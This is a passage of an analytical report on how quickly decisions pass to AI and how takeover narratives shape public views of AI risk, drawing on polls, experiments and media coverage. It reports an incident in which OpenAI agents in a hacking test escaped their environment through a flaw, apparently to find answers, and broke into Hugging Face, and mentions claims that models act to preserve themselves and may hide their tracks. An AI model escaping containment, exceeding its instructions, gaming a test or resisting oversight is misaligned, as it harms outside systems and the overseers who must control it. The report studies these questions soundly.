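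Capable AI couldn't shorten every delay. Suppose a hospital needs two years to install a cancer-screening system and reorganise around it, and three more for trials, approval and new guidelines. If AI made the first part instant, the hospital would still wait three years, because researchers must wait for missed cancers to appear. An office that needed the same two years but no trial or approval could start almost immediately. Capable AI would therefore probably widen the gap in speed between regulated decisions and the rest, making any single figure for the speed of takeover less useful.

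Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't remove such outside limits by improving its own design. As a warning, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is evidence against their judgement about recursive self-improvement, but weaker evidence against their main claim, because an AI company that delegates its own research to AI faces few of the obstacles that a hospital does.

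### Dan Williams on the limits of scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks most of them should concede more. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" of three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the third prediction most directly.

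Williams argues that sceptics should first admit how well people who expect rapid AI progress have forecast capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, and concludes that governments and the public have to allow for the possibility that those who expect rapid progress are right. Even the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and extent of AI progress, not its direction.

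Both points hold for delegation. Nobody in this debate expects people to take decisions back from machines on a large scale, and even Narayanan and Kapoor foresee a world in which AI does most tasks and people supervise. For institutions that have to adapt, though, most of the disagreement is about speed. If AI is eventually going to decide 90 percent of welfare claims, a country that takes 40 years to get there can test the systems, create rights of appeal and vote on the results, but one that takes three years probably can't.

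### Losing control without a takeoff

A slow transfer of decisions could still be dangerous. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This gives people leverage, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose that leverage and organisations have less reason to care what they want.

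Competition makes the transfer of decisions to AI hard to stop. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that limits AI may fear falling behind its rivals. People's losses of economic and political influence also reinforce each other. If most income comes from machines, their owners can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on taxing those owners has less to fear from everyone else. States that depend on oil revenue are a rough precedent, because many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government.

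Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people will still own and regulate the machines, and that firms have good commercial reasons to supervise them. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether formal rights remain effective once nobody depends on the people who hold them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't measure its speed. People should start to become unnecessary in its early stages, but there is little sign of that so far among ordinary American firms. Only 2 percent of those using AI told the Census Bureau that it had reduced employment.

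Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, of the research organisation RAND, have modelled how the same loss could happen inside a decision-making group. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux names three mechanisms. Automation can remove people from a decision, AI systems can in effect become members of the group, or AI can choose which options the group sees.

All three mechanisms could affect a panel of five officials that awards hardship grants by majority vote. The office might let software decide every small grant, so that the panel never meets about them. Removing the panel from these decisions is the easiest of the three mechanisms to notice, because the office has to change its procedure.

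The office might instead give two AI systems one vote each, so that a grant needs four votes out of seven. If the two systems always vote alike, they determine the outcome whenever two or three of the five officials are in favour. If each official is equally likely to vote either way, that happens in 20 of the 32 combinations, or 62.5 percent of the time, although the systems hold only 29 percent of the votes. Real officials agree with each other more often than this calculation assumes, so the true figure would be lower, but the two systems would still have more power than their share of the votes suggests. Breast screening in New South Wales already uses a version of this arrangement, in which software replaces one of the two initial readers.

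Finally, software might choose which applications reach the panel, just as ranking software can decide which job applications a recruiter opens. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest mechanism, because people don't know about the options they never see. The filtering might even feel like a relief, since it seems to make decisions easier.

Boudreaux recommends tracking trends, rather than single readings, in how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate would miss applications that software had filtered out before the panel met. Hardly any organisation publishes any of these figures, so nobody can yet say how far these mechanisms have gone.

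### Productivity and Nordhaus's tests

If machines were rapidly taking over the economy's work, national statistics should eventually show it. The economist William Nordhaus tested this idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computers can easily replace workers and keep getting cheaper, more and more output will come from capital, meaning machines, software and buildings. Productivity growth should then accelerate, and capital should grow faster than output and take a rising share of income. Nordhaus found that the data failed most of his tests. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that it would take about a century to reach the level the theory requires.

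US productivity growth still shows no surge. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1 percent in a year, close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of growth rates over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles every 33 years. If the growth rate doubled, it would still take 17 years.

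Income has shifted in the direction Nordhaus's theory requires. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 that their share is below half. But labour's share began to fall long before language models existed, and high profits at a few companies can lower it even if no machine replaces a worker.

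These figures are good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the American economy, but poor evidence about who makes its decisions. Cigna's doctors could refuse 300,000 claims in two months without any visible effect on national output per hour. The history of electricity also suggests that productivity can lag behind adoption by decades, so both sides would expect slow growth in 2026. People who hold the superintelligence perspective predict explosive growth only after much more capable systems arrive.

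### Predictions and the measured pace

The table compares three positions with the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly state their predictions for regulated fields and AI companies, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. Several other entries are inferences from each position's general argument, because neither Williams's summary of the superintelligence perspective nor Kulveit and colleagues' paper gives a rate for each sector.

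No single position fits every field. Medicine has mostly changed at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Their forecast of a gradual rise in automation fits AI companies badly, because AI-led research has grown so quickly at Anthropic. Mistakes do the most harm in war, yet the reported change was quickest there. This suggests that high stakes slow the transfer of decisions only when somebody has the power to enforce caution.

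| Field | AI as normal technology | Superintelligence perspective | Gradual disempowerment | Measured pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated fields | Slow, because of safety and law | Fast once AI far outperforms professionals | Steady, with each step hard to undo | UK radiology departments using AI: 69% to 75% in a year. Autonomous eye exams: up 1% by 2023. First certificate for unread mammograms in September 2026 |
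| War | No prediction | Fast, because rivals fear falling behind | Fast, while people keep the formal decision | One reported shift to bulk approval of targets within about two weeks; no figures over time |
| Ordinary firms | Slow, with people moving into supervision | Slow at first, then very fast | Gradual, with competition punishing firms that hold back | US firms using AI: 17.3% to 25.0% in about a year. Two thirds of users said it only assists |
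| AI companies | A gradual rise in automated research | Most research automated within a few years | Early and deep, because of competition | Research led by AI at Anthropic: under 1% to 26% in six months. People still approve major steps |

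## How talk of takeover shapes public views of AI risk

Voters judge how fast AI is taking over without data on override rates or automation levels. They hear company leaders announce a singularity and read headlines about agents that have "gone rogue". Pollsters can measure how worried people are, but only an experiment can show whether this kind of talk made them worry.

### Opinion polls since 2021

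In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the figures from the Pew Research Center's yearly surveys:

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
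| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Aged 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. The total has hardly moved since, but only because changes among age groups cancel out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup (2026) also found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

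Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said so and only 8 percent said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 63 percent told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing "too quickly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

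These two figures don't establish that a summer of alarming news changed nothing, because the polls differ in how they treat people with no opinion. In Pew's poll, 16 percent were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, the three answers about pace add up to 99 percent, so almost everyone picked one. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly", compared with 65 percent in the later poll. The results are therefore compatible with either no change or a fall in alarm, depending on what unsure people say when they have to choose, but they show no sign of a surge.

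Poll results on similar questions can differ within weeks. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of respondents said "too fast." When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents gave that answer, so the national figure must have been below 71 percent.

### Why a trend can't identify its cause

Concern jumped around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, when many people used a capable chatbot for the first time. Around the same time, in May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pew's total can't be used to work out how much of the 14-point rise came from the statement, ChatGPT or fear of losing work. A flat trend is just as hard to interpret, because one influence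 may have raised concern while another lowered it.

Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't wouldn't show whether the coverage made people more worried. Suppose 70 percent of those who read about the Hugging Face breach are worried about AI, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. The coverage may have frightened its readers, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it.

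The polls suggest that jobs matter at least as much as takeover. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, according to McClain and Park. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), named job losses, including his own, as his main concern. He then brought up *Terminator*, in which, as he put it, robots come back and kill everybody. A pollster would count his answer the same way whichever fear lay behind it.

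Two months after the breach, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more Americans worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested what happens when people read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

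Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a few introductory lines. Another read five about immediate dangers, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

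Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, participants who read the existential headlines should rate those harms lower. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines.

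| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
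| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and if none of the effects were real, about three or four of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

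The existential headlines slightly raised concern about existential harm. The effect was 0.28, the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point on a five-point scale and the rest had stayed where they were. There is no consistent sign that the headlines distracted readers from immediate harm, and in the first study concern about it rose slightly.

The exception is the second study, where people who read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less. This result barely missed the 5 percent significance threshold after adjustment, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. The simple average of the two estimates is a drop of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would be hard to notice in practice. But the third study included no Britons, who made up half of the second, so the headlines could still have affected them differently.

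In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equally significant if they happened, which is odd if participants took "existential" literally.

People can nonetheless endorse strong statements about extinction. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the researchers' statement that extinction risk should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Agreeing takes little effort, and a voter who agrees may otherwise rarely think about extinction.

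Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction hasn't moved the public to sustained action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favour talking about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. But the researchers work in communication about AI risk and want to know what mobilises people, and the most mobilising message isn't necessarily the most accurate.

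### How journalists describe AI

The effect of reading five headlines matters more if people see such headlines every day. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 article about the World Health Organization, borrows a distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI narratives. Strong narratives, such as the singularity, describe AI as humanlike, conscious, superintelligent or a threat to human existence. Weak narratives describe specific applications, such as software that reads mammograms. According to the article, public debate largely reproduces the strong narratives. Hoes and Gilardi similarly cite a study of British news headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often draws on existential themes.

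Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that AI companies offer good stories in their press releases, and that journalists on deadline may repeat the companies' wording without questioning it. Studies of coverage can show which stories are common, but not how readers interpret them. A truck driver, for example, may read about a superintelligent machine and still worry mainly about his own work.

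### Three accounts of the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. They got out of the test environment through a software flaw, apparently to look for the answers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the Hugging Face hack as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", and named two of the agents Philip and Alexander. Furze's *Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the essay got close to a million views in a weekend. The economist Christian Catalini objected that such language draws attention to the wrong problem. He argued that the models did not "want" to escape, and that the cause was a race between companies in which security is an obstacle. Anil Seth added that people might conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post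 About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel replied that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words for intention and collaboration.

Patel is right that asking what an agent is trying to get helps predict its next move. Even writers who blame OpenAI's staff find it hard to avoid describing the model in these terms. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), from the conservative American site Townhall, explains that the model chose its target because it "inferred" that Hugging Face might hold a solution. But words that help predict an agent's behaviour don't settle who is responsible for it, just as a dog's owner can know what the dog wants and still be liable if it bites someone.

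Most news reports used a simpler version, in which the model "went rogue". CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) used the phrase in its description of the story. The Week's editors asked "Have we lost control?" in the headline of *Rogue AI* (2026) and added that OpenAI's technology had "a mind of its own".

In the third account, a company failed to secure its own test. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, quoted in The Week, argue that because AI systems talk as we do, people fall for an "anthropomorphic seduction" that makes a security problem "sound like an awakening". They think the breach revealed a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI. Klingebiel explains how the word "rogue" can excuse the company by letting it suggest that the model is to blame instead of admitting that its experiment went wrong.

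There is evidence for the third account. Townhall, summarising an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that OpenAI's engineers saw the model exploit the flaw and chose not to intervene. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer as saying of some other accounts the models reached that "the front door was left open".

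Framing can make the same number sound different. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes a "swarm" of about 1,200 agents that coordinated on secret message boards. Townhall describes one model run 1,200 times. Both descriptions can be accurate, because copies of one model can exchange messages. Readers of the first account would probably picture a revolt, while readers of the second would probably picture a badly supervised batch job.

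### Warnings that keep the company responsible

Some people who reject the word "rogue" still find the incidents worrying. Furze argues that none of the year's incidents involved a rogue AI, and that this is why they should worry us. If agents break into outside systems while pursuing the goals their developers set, the problem could recur wherever people set similar goals and leave similar gaps. Mint's editorial *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* makes much the same argument, that there was no "Skynet moment" (a reference to the machine uprising in *Terminator*) but the models found routes their designers hadn't anticipated.

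In *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that current models behave in ways that preserve their own existence at people's expense. Yet he calls AI a product, which governments can regulate or pause. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects "a very rough ride" unless companies are liable for the harm they cause.

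Riemer and Peter are right that "going rogue" can hide a company's negligence, but a warning can avoid that by stating that OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions, that OpenAI had removed safeguards, and that it failed to contain the agents. This is also more informative than "human failure" alone, because an ordinary program left in the same test environment wouldn't have looked for a way out.

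The framing doesn't determine which policy people support either. Townhall cites human failure to argue against giving government more authority, while Marcus cites the companies' responsibility to argue for legal liability. Politicians can agree that engineers caused the breach and still disagree about what to do about the company that employs them.

### Is takeover talk marketing?

Some sceptics think companies exaggerate their models' powers to impress investors. Mint mentions the suspicion of "pre-listing theatrics", since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins blames the panic on a willingness to accept the industry's stories about powerful agents. Companies do have a motive to impress investors, but that doesn't show that a particular warning is false.

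The evidence is strongly against the claim that OpenAI staged the breach. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to say that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the attack from end to end, and it said so on July 16, before it knew that OpenAI was the source. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that law enforcement got involved and that OpenAI didn't notice for several days. That is hard to reconcile with the report that engineers watched the model exploit the flaw, unless they saw it leave the test environment and missed what it did next, but both accounts make OpenAI look bad.

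A milder and more plausible claim is that OpenAI described a real failure in a way that made its models sound impressive. Klingebiel notes that the company benefited twice, by presenting its models as dangerous and itself as responsible. The claim is hard to prove without internal messages about how staff chose the wording, and it can't explain every warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. People rarely promote an industry's products by asking for the means to slow it down, though a slower pace might suit companies that are already ahead.

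### Is it a distraction?

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the simplest version of this complaint, that people who worry about extinction worry less about biased hiring. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the study tested what individuals think after reading headlines. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, so discussing extinction could still leave it less time for present harms, even if its members worry about both.

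*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction of individuals but leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, notes that existential risk reached the agenda in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. But governments also continued to address ordinary automated decisions. The Robodebt commission reported that same year, and Colorado passed its first law on such decisions a year later. These two examples can't show how much more governments would have done without the discussion of existential risk.

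### Does calling it hype breed complacency?

Platformer compares people who dismiss the breach as a stunt with people who deny climate change. The Nation argues that the year's incidents have made dismissal untenable. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the breach and says it "feels like" more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra fears agents may hide their tracks better next time, so the public may not get another warning this clear.

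These arguments concern whether complacency would be dangerous, and they can be right even if few people are complacent. There is less evidence that describing AI as hype makes people complacent than there is on distraction. The share of American adults who are concerned about AI has stayed at about half since 2023, despite plenty of both hype and debunking. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The public is hardly complacent, though it might have been more worried if nobody had mentioned hype.

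Exaggeration could also cause complacency. If people hear that the singularity has arrived and then go to work as usual, they may take the next warning less seriously. Neither this effect nor the danger from debunking has been tested. It helps to judge the claims separately, since a reader can reject Altman's statement that we are in the singularity and still accept that agents broke into outside systems without permission.

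### What an experiment could still test

Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions in the same survey that showed them the headlines, so their results don't show whether the effects last a week. They also didn't compare words such as "rogue", "takeover" or "singularity" with plainer descriptions of the same event. They ran their studies two years before the breach, when headlines about AI escaping control were mostly about the future.

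A direct test could give three groups the same facts about the breach, told as an awakening, as a model going rogue or as a security failure, and ask whether the company should be liable. For a comparison between two shares, a common rule of thumb for the number of people per group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size. If about half of people would hold the company liable and the researchers want to detect a shift of five points, they need 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 1,600 people per group. Three groups would take 4,800 people, as many as Hoes and Gilardi's third study. If only 60 percent came back for a second survey a month later, the researchers would have to start with 8,000.

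The same experiment could test whether dramatic framings hide the gradual delegation of decisions to AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert said the top misconception is that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly. Furze gives a small example of what dramatic stories can crowd out, in which somebody's AI assistant bumped an Australian gym-goer off a waiting list.

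The polls can't settle this, because "keeping AI under human control" could mean being able to shut down a runaway system or having a caseworker read each benefit refusal before it is sent. Someone who has just read about a swarm of agents may think only of the first meaning, and be satisfied with a welfare office where an official signs every letter without reading it. Researchers could test this by describing that office to all three groups and asking whether a human is in control there.
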